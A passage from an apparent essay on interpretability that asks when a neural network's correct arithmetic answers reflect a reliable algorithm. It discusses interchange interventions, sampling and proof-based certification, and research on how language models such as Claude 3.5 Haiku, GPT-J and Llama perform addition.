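Suppose someone creates a hundred million networks with random weights and keeps one that gets three test sums right. If the network is large enough and meets the theorem's other conditions on those three inputs, some map matches it perfectly to ordinary column addition. But the network got those sums right by luck, as the guesser did, and it will almost certainly get the next one wrong. Researchers could not tell this from the perfect match. If they look only at accuracy on swaps, even a network that gets the test sums wrong could pass.

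### Restrict the map

The obvious reply is to allow only linear maps. The recipe for the stored sums then fails, because it has to choose a separate state for each of 117,306 combinations. A rotation of 16 activations has only 120 adjustable numbers, so if it gives the predicted answer in nearly all of a million swaps, that success must be due mostly to the network.

Sutter and colleagues provide good evidence for this restriction. They trained networks to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each state that a certain pair of objects matches. One algorithm works out "P and Q" and "Q and R" separately. Another works out Q and "P or R" separately and reaches the same answer. They used swaps during training to make each network use one of these algorithms, so they knew which one a search should find. The table gives the approximate scores with linear maps, from the second layer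 on.

| Algorithm the network learned | Score for "P and Q", "Q and R" | Score for Q, "P or R" |
|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Q, "P or R" | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Linear maps identified the right algorithm both times. With non-linear maps, both algorithms scored close to 1.00 in both networks, so the scores no longer showed which one each network had learned.

The restriction also has some justification. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention the common argument that later parts of a system can probably easily use any information that a linear function can extract. The restriction also doesn't rule out the Clock. The angle at each frequency is not a weighted sum of activations, but its cosine and sine can be, and a rotation can separate these two numbers from everything else.

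Some networks store information in ways that no rotation can separate. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols, storing each symbol as the direction of a pattern of activity and its place in the sequence as the pattern's size. A failed search with linear maps therefore does not show that the algorithm is absent. Geiger, Harding and Icard add that nobody has yet found a large pretrained language model that stores a variable of an algorithm non-linearly.

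Linear maps can also make a match too easy to find. A rotation of 512 activations has 130,816 adjustable numbers, so a search has many more options than it would with a rotation of 16. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, so even these maps may compute part of the answer themselves. They see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow for a better score. Researchers who used probes had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be, and never settled it.

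So the same search is worth running on a copy of the network with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any algorithm, so its score gives a rough idea of how much the map contributes. In the experiment with names, this control shows that the non-linear maps can produce a match even when the network has learned nothing. But researchers can't simply subtract the untrained network's score from the trained network's. The two smallest Pythia models scored lower after training than before it, possibly because training had made the relevant information harder for the map to reach.

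A more demanding control is a trained network that uses a different method, as in the experiment with P, Q and R. For modular addition, researchers could build a network that stores every sum and check that their search does not find the Clock in it.

Nanda and colleagues did not train a flexible map, so these problems affect their evidence much less. They instead removed waves they had noticed in their network's weights, which ruined its answers. A map cannot have done the addition in that experiment, since removing a wave does not supply an answer.

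### Try the match on new inputs

Another reply is to require the match to hold on inputs that weren't used to find the map. The map in the proof is an extreme case of overfitting because it has a separate entry for every combination. The theorem doesn't imply that someone could find this map from a sample, or that a map fitted to a sample would work on other inputs.

How useful this test is depends on how new the inputs are. In the main experiment with names, training and testing used different sentences but the same names, and the untrained models still scored 100%. When Sutter and colleagues tested with entirely different names, they could no longer find a match in the untrained model with 410 million weights. In the trained version, the non-linear map still scored 100% and the linear map scored fairly high.

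For sums, a better test would leave every swap that involves 36 out of the training data and then check whether the map works on those swaps. Holding back only some pairs of numbers would not be enough, because a flexible map can learn what to do with 36 from other training pairs that include it. A map that has learned the Clock's circle should pass the stricter test, since the network places 36 on the same circle as the other numbers, while a map that has learned a separate entry for each number would have no entry for 36.

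Whether a network runs an algorithm does not seem to depend on how somebody found the map. The same map would describe the network equally well if a researcher had fitted it to every input or guessed it. But success on new inputs is still evidence about the map, because a map that someone can find from a small part of the range has to rely on regularities in the network, and the map in the proof relies on none.

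### Accept the match and ask for more

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept the theorem's conclusion that, in a minimal sense, these networks implement all those algorithms, because the map gives control over the network. Anyone who knows the map can set the algorithm's variables one at a time and get the predicted results, and they suggest reading the proof as a recipe for doing so. But they deny that all true claims of this kind are explanatory.

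They illustrate the difference with a circuit for the task with two pairs of objects. One part compares the first pair, but this comparison has no effect on the answer, which a separate part works out directly from all four objects. With a suitable map, the circuit still implements the algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. But to set the first comparison to a chosen value under this map, a researcher has to replace the rule that computes the answer. Many people would say the circuit doesn't really use that algorithm. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

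A good explanation, in their view, should help predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs, one of shapes and one of faces, are both matched or both mismatched. If the child does this by first comparing the items within each pair, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. An algorithm that fits only the original trials gives no reason to expect this.

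The minimal notion is too weak for the implementation condition, which has to exclude the network that got three sums right by chance. The condition needs a match that supports predictions. Once people have settled the task, luck does not depend on what they want explained, even though Geiger, Harding and Icard tie good explanations to the interests of those who use them. The task determines what the explanation must predict, namely the network's answers to the other questions in the range, and whether those predictions come true does not depend on anyone's interests.

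### Several algorithms for one network

Even under sensible restrictions, more than one algorithm may fit a network. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) report a result from Méloux and colleagues' *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the relationship between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many. Several algorithms can fit the same network, and one algorithm can fit different parts of it.

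It is sometimes harmless for several descriptions to fit the same system. A biologist can describe a heart as a pump or as a mass of contracting cells, and both are true. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a neural network likewise has no single correct division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. On this view, finding two good descriptions of a network is no reason to reject either.

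Several matches also don't make an answer lucky, as long as they hold on the whole range. If two algorithms both match a network on every input, including runs without swaps, they both give the network's outputs, so if one is correct on the range, the other is too. The danger comes from testing only some of the inputs. Ordinary addition and the method that drops every carry give the same results for sums without carrying. A network might match both on those sums, and a correctness proof for ordinary addition would then not be a reliable guide to what the network does with 36 + 59, which requires a carry.

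Sun and Toneva avoid choosing a description by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, whatever it is. They define two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every such network, so their test works with a sample. It makes variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. In each of n rounds it asks twice, once for each network, whether a variant's activations are at least as close to those of another variant of the same network as to those of the other network. If s is the number of times the answer is yes, the score is

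1 − |s/n − 1|.

If variants always resemble their own network more closely, s is 2n and the score is 0. If they do so only half the time, s is n and the score is 1, so the test cannot distinguish the two groups.

They tried this on networks that judge whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six methods by hand, four based on sorting and two based on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. Pairs of networks that used the same method got high scores. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, but pairs that combined a sorting method with a counting method averaged only 0.01.

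The test also separated two families of language models on the task with names. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models and Pythia models solve that task with different circuits. The average score was 0.73 within one family, 0.92 within the other, and 0.13 between the two.

This could save a lot of work, because if researchers establish that a small network runs a correct algorithm, a high score would be evidence that a larger one runs it too. It would not be proof, because the score comes from a sample and measures closeness with linear functions, so the doubts about linear maps apply here too. Two networks that share a faulty algorithm would also get a high score.

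### Checks for a claimed match

Before anyone uses a match to argue that a network's answers are not lucky, it should pass these checks:

1. The network gives the right answers when nobody intervenes, and the researchers report this separately from the accuracy on swaps.
2. The researchers chose the kind of map before the search, and used a linear one unless they had independent evidence that the network stores the variables in another way.
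3. The same search scores much lower on an untrained copy of the network, and on a trained network that uses a different method.
4. The match holds for numbers that were absent from the swaps used to find the map.
5. Rival algorithms score lower, or else they are also provably correct on the whole range.

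## Establish the inputs on which the result holds

A network can run an algorithm on small numbers and do something else on large ones, so a claim that it runs the algorithm has to state the range of inputs for which this is true.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke described an extreme case in 1982. Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke's function quus gives the same results as addition for every sum this person has tried:

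x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

68 + 57 is 125, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Kripke's sceptical question, which *Machines of Meaning* (2024) discusses, is whether a person meant plus or quus by "+" in the past. Every sum they have done fits both functions, so some other fact about them would have to settle the question. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) raises the same problem for language models and concludes that a model based only on finite past uses cannot capture what "plus" means.

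A network's past answers cannot show whether it adds or "quadds" either, but its structure can help. To quadd, the toy network that computes h = a + b would need an extra part that activates only when an input is 57 or more and then gives 5 the highest score. If a researcher has traced every connection to the scores and found no such part, the network does not quadd, even if nobody has given it a number above 56.

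One objection is that a finite machine never determines which function over infinitely many inputs it computes. Say the toy network can score only the answers from 0 to 198. The highest score goes to the candidate closest to h, so the network gives 198 for 150 + 150, although no part of it checks the size of its inputs. With more candidates, it would still fail at larger numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Infinitely many functions agree with addition on every sum that a given machine can do. Appealing to a larger machine of the same design doesn't single out addition, because someone has to decide which features of the design to keep, and choosing the ones that make it add assumes that addition is the right function.

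The objection defeats the claim that a network adds all whole numbers, but not the claim that it adds every pair of whole numbers up to 99, because that range is finite. Kripke also wanted a fact about which answer the speaker ought to give. A network does not have to supply that standard, because the people who set the task have already decided what counts as correct.

### Check every answer

If a network that adds modulo 113 gets all 12,769 pairs right, knowing its algorithm adds no evidence that its answers are correct. But knowing the algorithm does explain the answers, and it lets researchers predict how changes to the network, such as deleting a frequency, would affect them. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, say that running a network's hidden layer on every input provides no understanding of how the layer works. Exhaustive checks also soon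 become impossible as the number of inputs grows. There are 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits, and a computer checking a billion pairs a second would need more than 3,000 years.

A complete, correct lookup table would pass the same check. Whether someone who reads an answer from it knows the sum depends on where the entries came from. If someone calculated them, the table preserves the results much as memory does. If they came from spinning a wheel and all happened to be right, a reader who trusts the table has true beliefs but would have trusted a table full of errors just as much.

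An exhaustive check removes that worry for anyone who knows about it. But the checker needs the correct sums, so a person or program must already have added all 12,769 pairs by a method there is reason to trust. The reader's knowledge then rests on that method, not on the table. The same is true of a network that people trust only because they have checked all its answers.

### Test a random sample

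When there are too many inputs to check, researchers can test a random sample. If a share r of all swaps fail, 1,000 random swaps all succeed with probability (1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% once r is more than about 0.3%. So 1,000 swaps without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that at most about 0.3% of all swaps fail. For a network that adds modulo 113, there are about 163 million ways to choose a base and a source, so nearly half a million swaps could still fail.

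This calculation assumes that the researcher fixed the number of tests in advance. Someone who keeps checking the results and stops when they are good will overstate the match. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides bounds that remain valid however often the researcher checks, but the researcher must first state which inputs and interventions the claim covers.

Asiaee tried this on a network that recognises handwritten digits, after cutting one of its layers from 512 units to the 256 whose activity varied most. Each test swapped each remaining unit with a fixed probability and compared the cut network's answer with the original's. A second experiment tested GPT-2 small on identifying which of two people receives something. Asiaee corrupted the prompts, restored the original activations of 13 attention heads (components that move information between words), and measured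 how much of the model's preference for the right name returned. The table shows how many tests are needed to establish an average of at least 90% or 95%.

| Experiment | Average score | Tests for 90% | Tests for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each unit swapped with probability 10% | 0.990 | 64 | 252 |
| Digits, each unit swapped with probability 50% | 0.689 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Names, 13 attention heads restored | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

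An older statistical method, which ignores how much the results vary, needed 1,141 tests instead of 64. The first two rows are for the same network and the same kind of images, so a certified score is valid only for the stated mix of interventions. *BlockCert* (2025) similarly distinguishes its own certificates, which record how closely a simplified model matches the original on particular prompts, from formal proofs, which cover every input that meets their assumptions.

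Sampling works badly when failures are rare and scattered. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) studied systems that judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers is right. They started with a small logic circuit that does this perfectly. Adding one gate can make the circuit accept every proposed sum for one particular value of the first number, while leaving its other answers unchanged. Each test uses only one first number, so it can expose only one of these faulty versions. For numbers with n binary digits, ruling them all out takes at least 2ⁿ tests.

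They also found scattered errors in networks that nobody had tampered with. They trained 150 transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for each of three number lengths, and supplied the correct carries during training. The networks passed two checks, each on up to 20,000 pairs of numbers. On pairs held back from both checks, errors appeared in one of the 150 networks for 8-digit binary numbers, 10 of the 150 for 10-digit numbers and 44 of the 150 for 12-digit numbers.

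No two of the ten faulty 10-digit networks answered the same question wrongly. Ten well-chosen questions would expose them all, but a random sample would need to include 3,010,601 of the roughly 3.15 million held-back questions to have a 95% chance of doing so. A sample with no errors is therefore evidence of a low failure rate, but the implementation condition requires the network to run the algorithm on every input in the range.

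### Sort the inputs

A match that fails on some inputs may still hold on a smaller range. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for such a range automatically. They keep only the questions that a network answers correctly and try swaps in both directions between pairs of them. Then they search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs pass both swaps, and train a classifier to recognise new members of the group.

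In one experiment, the language model Gemma-2-2B read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answered questions about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the right statement by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed both swaps, but most questions in the good group were about the first three statements or the last one. On new questions about those four positions, swaps succeeded 90% of the time. They succeeded 98% of the time when the classifier used the model's internal features instead of the positions.

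A high score within a group can also be uninformative. In Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues tested activations that were supposed to hold the language spoken in a city. The score was about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones, but only 14.3% overall, because swaps between languages mostly failed. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so success there is weak evidence that the activations hold the language.

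To judge luck by sorting, a researcher must do two more things. Li and colleagues discard wrong answers at the start, so the researcher must separately check that the network answers correctly throughout the chosen range. The range must also be defined so that people can tell whether a question belongs to it before they know whether the answer is right. This allows "questions about the first three statements" but rules out "questions that the network gets right", a range on which every network is perfect.

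### Prove a bound

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, then copy the number with the most weight. Gross and colleagues used this understanding to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's parameters. They proved that this minimum is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the parameters are.

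| Method | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method relies on a proof that if a network is right on certain simpler inputs, it is also right on more complicated inputs built from the same numbers. The third saves more work by assuming the worst about whatever it does not examine, which is why the guarantee is 70.2% even though the network's true accuracy is 99.92%.

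Shorter proofs need a better understanding of the network, and any gap in that understanding loosens the bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore describes such proofs as a test for any causal explanation of a network. The main difficulty is noise, the small unexplained errors in different parts of a network. These errors may largely cancel in practice, but a proof's bound has to cover the worst way they could combine unless someone can show otherwise. In one case, Gross and colleagues' bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the error itself.

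Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the proposed algorithm exactly, and calculates its margin. It then bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the ideal ones, and counts an input as proved only if the margin is larger than this possible error. For those inputs, the proof shows that the network's own answers are correct, and not only the formula. The program also identifies which inputs it has proved, which a guarantee of 95% accuracy alone would not do, so a researcher can use those inputs as the range.

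The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. It guaranteed nothing for roughly half of the networks, and many of these departed from the proposed algorithm. An earlier explanation of such networks produced no useful guarantee for any of them. Other researchers had tested that explanation with interventions, but these gave similar results on a network where the explanation could not be true. Wu and colleagues conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a useless bound is only weak evidence against it.

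For modular addition, Yip and colleagues found that the hidden layer of Pizza networks with p = 59 approximates the area under a curve, with each unit contributing one thin rectangle. They used this to prove, without running every pair, that the relative error of the approximation is at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. The actual errors are only 0.03 to 0.05, so the proof leaves most of the layer's accuracy unexplained. They also found weaker waves at twice each main frequency. These raise the right answer's score when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the circle, where the Pizza's margin is smallest.

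So far, people have had to write these proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks down the activations in many layers into one shared list of features. The resulting bounds are informative for single layers of a small story-writing model, but they guarantee nothing about the whole model.

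Other researchers prove results for a small region around a given input. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits in image-recognition networks whose output provably stays close to the full network's throughout such a region. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, do something similar for how transformers distribute attention. These methods suit images, which can change gradually, better than sums, because 36 and 37 are separate inputs and a small region around one need not contain the other.

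### Correct answers outside the range

Suppose a network adds modulo 113 when both inputs are below 57, and outputs 5 otherwise. A researcher who has established only that it adds correctly when both inputs are below 57 asks for 60 + 58. The network answers 5, which is correct, because 118 leaves remainder 5 when divided by 113. But 5 is the right answer for only 107 of the 9,520 pairs with at least one input of 57 or more. The network was right by luck, although it runs a correct algorithm when both inputs are smaller.

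A correct answer outside the range can also be reliable without a guarantee. Half of the faulty 12-digit networks in Back de Luca and Fountoulakis's experiment made at most about 15 errors on some 59 million held-back questions. Someone who relies on one of their correct judgments may well know the answer, even though the network does not run a correct algorithm on the whole range. Redrawing the range to exclude the errors would not help, because nobody could identify those questions in advance.

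A network may also run the correct algorithm on inputs that nobody has tested or covered with a proof. Its answers on those inputs are not lucky, because the implementation condition depends on what the system does, not on what anyone has shown. But people who know only its record on smaller numbers cannot tell it apart from a network that quadds.

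## Judge a language model's answer to a sum

A large language model learns by predicting the next token in text, rather than from a list of labelled sums. A token may be a word, part of a word or a number. Some of the text contains arithmetic, so the model learns addition along with other skills, and the parts of it that add may also be used for other tasks.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. The model follows two paths at the same time, one that estimates the sum and one that works out its last digit. It does this instead of recalling a memorised answer or carrying digits as pupils learn to do.

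The researchers found these paths by training a second network to imitate Haiku's internal computation using features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of input. On the rough path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that pair of endings, which activates one for sums ending in 5. This works like looking up the pair in a memorised table of one-digit sums. Together, the two paths give 95 the highest score.

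The researchers then reversed the effect of particular features and reran the model. Reversing the feature for the ending 6 changed only the last digit of the output, from 95 to 98. Reversing the feature for the ending 9 instead gave 91. If the model had used the remaining digit twice, that would explain the first result, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but not the second, since 6 + 6 ends in 2. Interventions on the rough path had little effect on the last-digit path.

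Replacing a feature in a different text gives clearer evidence. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, which the model can work out by adding 36 to 1959. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active here too. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998, as it would if it were using a table of last digits. This resembles an interchange intervention on one step of the calculation.

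Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even for short prompts, and that the tools may introduce artefacts. Given the results of the interventions, both paths probably contributed to the answer 95, but other parts of the computation may have contributed too.

### When an estimate and a last digit are enough

Suppose the last digit is right. The method picks the number nearest to the estimate that has this last digit. If the estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the method always gives the true sum, because any other number with the same last digit is at least 10 away from the true sum and therefore more than 5 away from the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the method picks 95, which is 3 away, over 85, which is 7 away.

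A network can find the nearest number with the right last digit by adding up scores, though it has no separate step that searches for it. Suppose each candidate n scores −|n − e|, where e is the estimate, plus a bonus B if its last digit is right. The true sum s then scores B − |s − e|, while a candidate with the wrong last digit scores at most 0. With an estimate of 92 and a bonus of 2, the network would output 92. With a bonus of at least 5, it gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

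If the estimate is exactly 5 out, two answers tie. If it is between 5 and 15 out, the answer is wrong by exactly 10. There are only 100 pairs of last digits, so researchers can easily check the part of the method that handles them. Whether a right answer is lucky then depends on how often the estimate misses by 5 or more.

Some natural estimates are too rough. Rounding both numbers in 36 + 59 to the nearest ten gives 40 + 60 = 100, which is equally far from 95 and 105. If numbers ending in 5 round up, this method is close enough for 69 of the 100 pairs of last digits, gives a tie for 10 and gives the wrong answer for 21. Rounding only the second number gives 36 + 60 = 96, which is close enough. That method is never off by more than 5, and is off by exactly 5 only when the second number ends in 5.

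The model also uses its estimate in place of carrying. If one number is in the thirties, the other is in the fifties and the sum ends in 5, the sum must be 85 or 95. To tell which, a pupil checks whether the last digits, 6 and 9, add up to at least 10, while the model uses the estimated size.

Haiku's estimate for this sum was off by about 3, so if the tracing is right, the answer came from a combination that works. That is reasonable evidence for the third clause of the implementation condition, which concerns the particular answer. The first two clauses require the estimate to be close enough for every pair in the range. The researchers' plots show when individual features are active for all 10,000 pairs of numbers up to 99, but not how far off the combined estimate can be. Larger numbers also need a more precise estimate, since an error of 5 is about 5% of 95 but only 0.05% of 9,500.

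### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models, each with about six to eight billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

All three models represent numbers on a generalised helix. One coordinate increases linearly with the number, and the others place it on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The first three circles give the last digit, while the fourth circle and the linear coordinate give the size.

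To test whether the models use this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a model on a sum, then changed the first number and ran it again. In the second run, they inserted information about the original number and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. In GPT-J, the score rose by 8.34 at the best layer when they inserted the full activations, by 7.21 when they inserted only the part that fitted the helix, and by only 3.09 when they inserted a fit using powers of the number. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the flexibility of the fit alone does not explain the result.

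In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the last position in the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the models use a form of the Clock, a method that adds numbers as angles, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two helices. The helix for the sum explained less in Llama3.1-8B, which they think probably also uses other methods.

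With the circles, some wrong answers score much closer to the correct answer than others do. The table shows how candidate answers would score if the model used the Clock's formula and gave the four circles equal weight.

| Distance from the right answer | Circle of 2 | Circle of 5 | Circle of 10 | Circle of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.998 | 1.12 |
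| 2 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

An answer that is off by 100 ties with the right one except on the straight line, so only the line can separate 95 from 195. Apart from such cases, the wrong answers that score closest to the right one are off by 10. GPT-J's mistakes fit this pattern, since its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. A forgotten carry would make an answer 10 too low, but Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10. They suspect that the model goes wrong when it turns the helix for the sum into scores.

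These mistakes have the right last digit but the wrong size, as they would if an estimate missed by more than 5, so the helix is compatible with the two paths in Haiku. Size information alone would not be enough to give the exact sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representation of the numbers. The line fit very well, but adding along it gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, against more than 80% for GPT-J itself. A line must be accurate to within half a unit to give the exact sum by itself, but it can be off by 4 if something else supplies the last digit.

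### Partial rules or one algorithm

An earlier study seems to contradict the claim that these models run the Clock. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models on the four basic operations. They tested Llama3-8B on numbers and results up to 1,000 and found that about 200 neurons (individual internal units) in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough for the model to give correct answers.

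In Llama3-8B, 91% of these neurons followed a rule that people could recognise. For example, one responds to subtractions whose results fall between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder or a pattern of digits. Together, the rules usually give the correct answer the highest score, though no single rule determines it. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a robust algorithm and memorised answers.

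To test each rule, they switched off all the neurons that followed it. Accuracy on questions the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other questions. In another test, they switched off neurons from several rules that applied to the same question. Switching off 25 such neurons per layer in Pythia-6.9B reduced accuracy almost to zero.

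Much of the disagreement is about how to describe the same parts. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 contributes to an estimate of size, and one that responds to a particular remainder after division by 10 helps determine the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark also described GPT-J's most important neurons with formulas that combine waves and a straight line, and these formulas preserved about 75% of the real neurons' performance.

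People still disagree about whether the whole combination counts as one algorithm, but the judgment about luck depends on whether someone can prove that the combination gives the right answer. A collection of partial rules can pass this test. Suppose 20 rules pick out the ranges 0–9, 10–19 and so on up to 190–199, and another 10 rules pick out the last digits. Each range contains exactly one number with a given last digit, so these 30 rules can identify every sum up to 198.

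The proof works only if each rule applies exactly where it should. Nikankin and colleagues found that some neurons fail to respond to questions their rule covers. They also compared 50 questions that Llama3-8B got right with 50 it got wrong. The questions it got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's score. So the model had enough rules for these questions, but they raised the right answer's score too little.

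Accuracy alone shows that the three models in the helix study do not meet the implementation condition for all pairs up to 99. GPT-J gets about 1,950 of those sums wrong, and even Llama3.1-8B gets about 200 wrong. All three do worse on larger numbers, so one of them might meet the condition on a smaller range that researchers set in advance. A correct answer from Llama3.1-8B may also be reliable even though the model does not meet the condition, a possibility the last section allowed for systems with rare errors.

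### Longer sums and different wordings

Later studies cover longer numbers and other prompts, but they do not agree on one general mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says that a unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic "remains open".

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested the model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer one digit at a time from the left, so it needs each carry before it has written the digits to the right. Wen and colleagues propose that it estimates a quantity they call the carry potential. For the tens column of 36 + 59, the potential is 15/10, or 1.5, and the carry is the whole-number part, 1. In longer sums, every column further to the right also contributes, but each counts a tenth as much as the one to its left.

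According to their model, the network estimates this potential with a small random error and rounds down. A typical error of about 0.05 best fits Qwen3-4B's mistakes. With an error of that size, the chance of a wrong carry is about 16% if the true potential is 0.05 from a whole number, and practically zero if it is halfway between two whole numbers, such as 1.5. The actual mistakes cluster near whole numbers, and the formula accounts for about 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors.

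They also pushed the activations in the direction that separates a carry of 1 from a carry of 2. This changed the digit the model would write, and cases near the threshold needed a smaller push. So the model uses the information in that direction.

This account lets people identify risky sums before they see the model's answer, so it could help define a range. It also suggests why a model might add short numbers correctly and fail on longer ones. The sum 4,444 + 5,555 is 9,999, while 4,445 + 5,555 is 10,000. The carry potential just to the left of the thousands column is 0.9999 for the first sum and exactly 1 for the second. An estimate with a typical error of 0.05 cannot reliably distinguish these values, but the schoolbook method can because it works from the right and keeps each carry exact.

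Wen and colleagues could often read the correct digit from the activations even when Qwen3-4B wrote the wrong one. They used two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential, to replace outputs that fit neither, which raised per-digit accuracy from 86.3% to 89.6%. But a probe's success does not show that the model used the correct digit, let alone knew it.

The format of a question also affects whether a model answers correctly. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, presented calculations to three Llama 3 models as equations, word problems and Python code. On 2,520 multiplications, the largest model was right 75.4% of the time with equations, 65.3% with word problems and 96.9% with code. Anyone making a claim about a model's multiplication therefore has to specify which formats it covers as well as which numbers.

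They also found a group of neurons that the models use for all three formats. When a model solved a calculation in one format but not another, they copied these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

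Naganna and colleagues conclude that most of these failures come from different activity in a shared circuit. The repair is weaker evidence about how the circuit adds, because they copied activity from the later layers, where the answer is already becoming available. The transfer may therefore have supplied the answer. As with swapping a whole sum, the result would look much the same if the model used a lookup table.

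Llama models also use addition where people might not expect it. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator* describes how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month comes six months after August. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. A 12-month Clock would not need this conversion. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also describes Llama using base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

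### Examples that make a model add 1

A model that can add correctly may give false sums if the prompt contains false examples. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, gave six models examples such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by a new sum. With numbers up to 999, all six models added 1 to the true answer at least some of the time, and did so more often with more examples. With eight examples, Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 did so almost every time.

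In Gemma-2 9B, Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 to a small group of attention heads. Some heads record that the examples' answers differ from the model's predictions. Others carry this difference to the new question and raise the score of the next number up. The researchers replaced the output of six heads in the second group with what those heads produced on a prompt with correct examples. With 16 examples and numbers up to 9, the model followed the false pattern 86% of the time before the change and gave the true sum every time after it. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

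The model therefore seems to work out the true sum and then add 1. A false answer here does not show that the model cannot calculate the true one. A person who sees the same examples might answer 7 for 3 + 3 because 7 correctly continues the pattern, while knowing that the sum is 6.

The experiment is still a problem for a general claim that the model gives true sums, because the model answers the same question differently after different examples. The range has to include the prompts people will use. The third clause matters too, since the model can run a correct addition algorithm and then output something else, like the clerk who adds correctly but reports the number on the wheel. The model could also be right by accident. If it miscalculated 36 + 59 as 94 and then added 1 because of false examples, it would output 95.

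### The method the model describes

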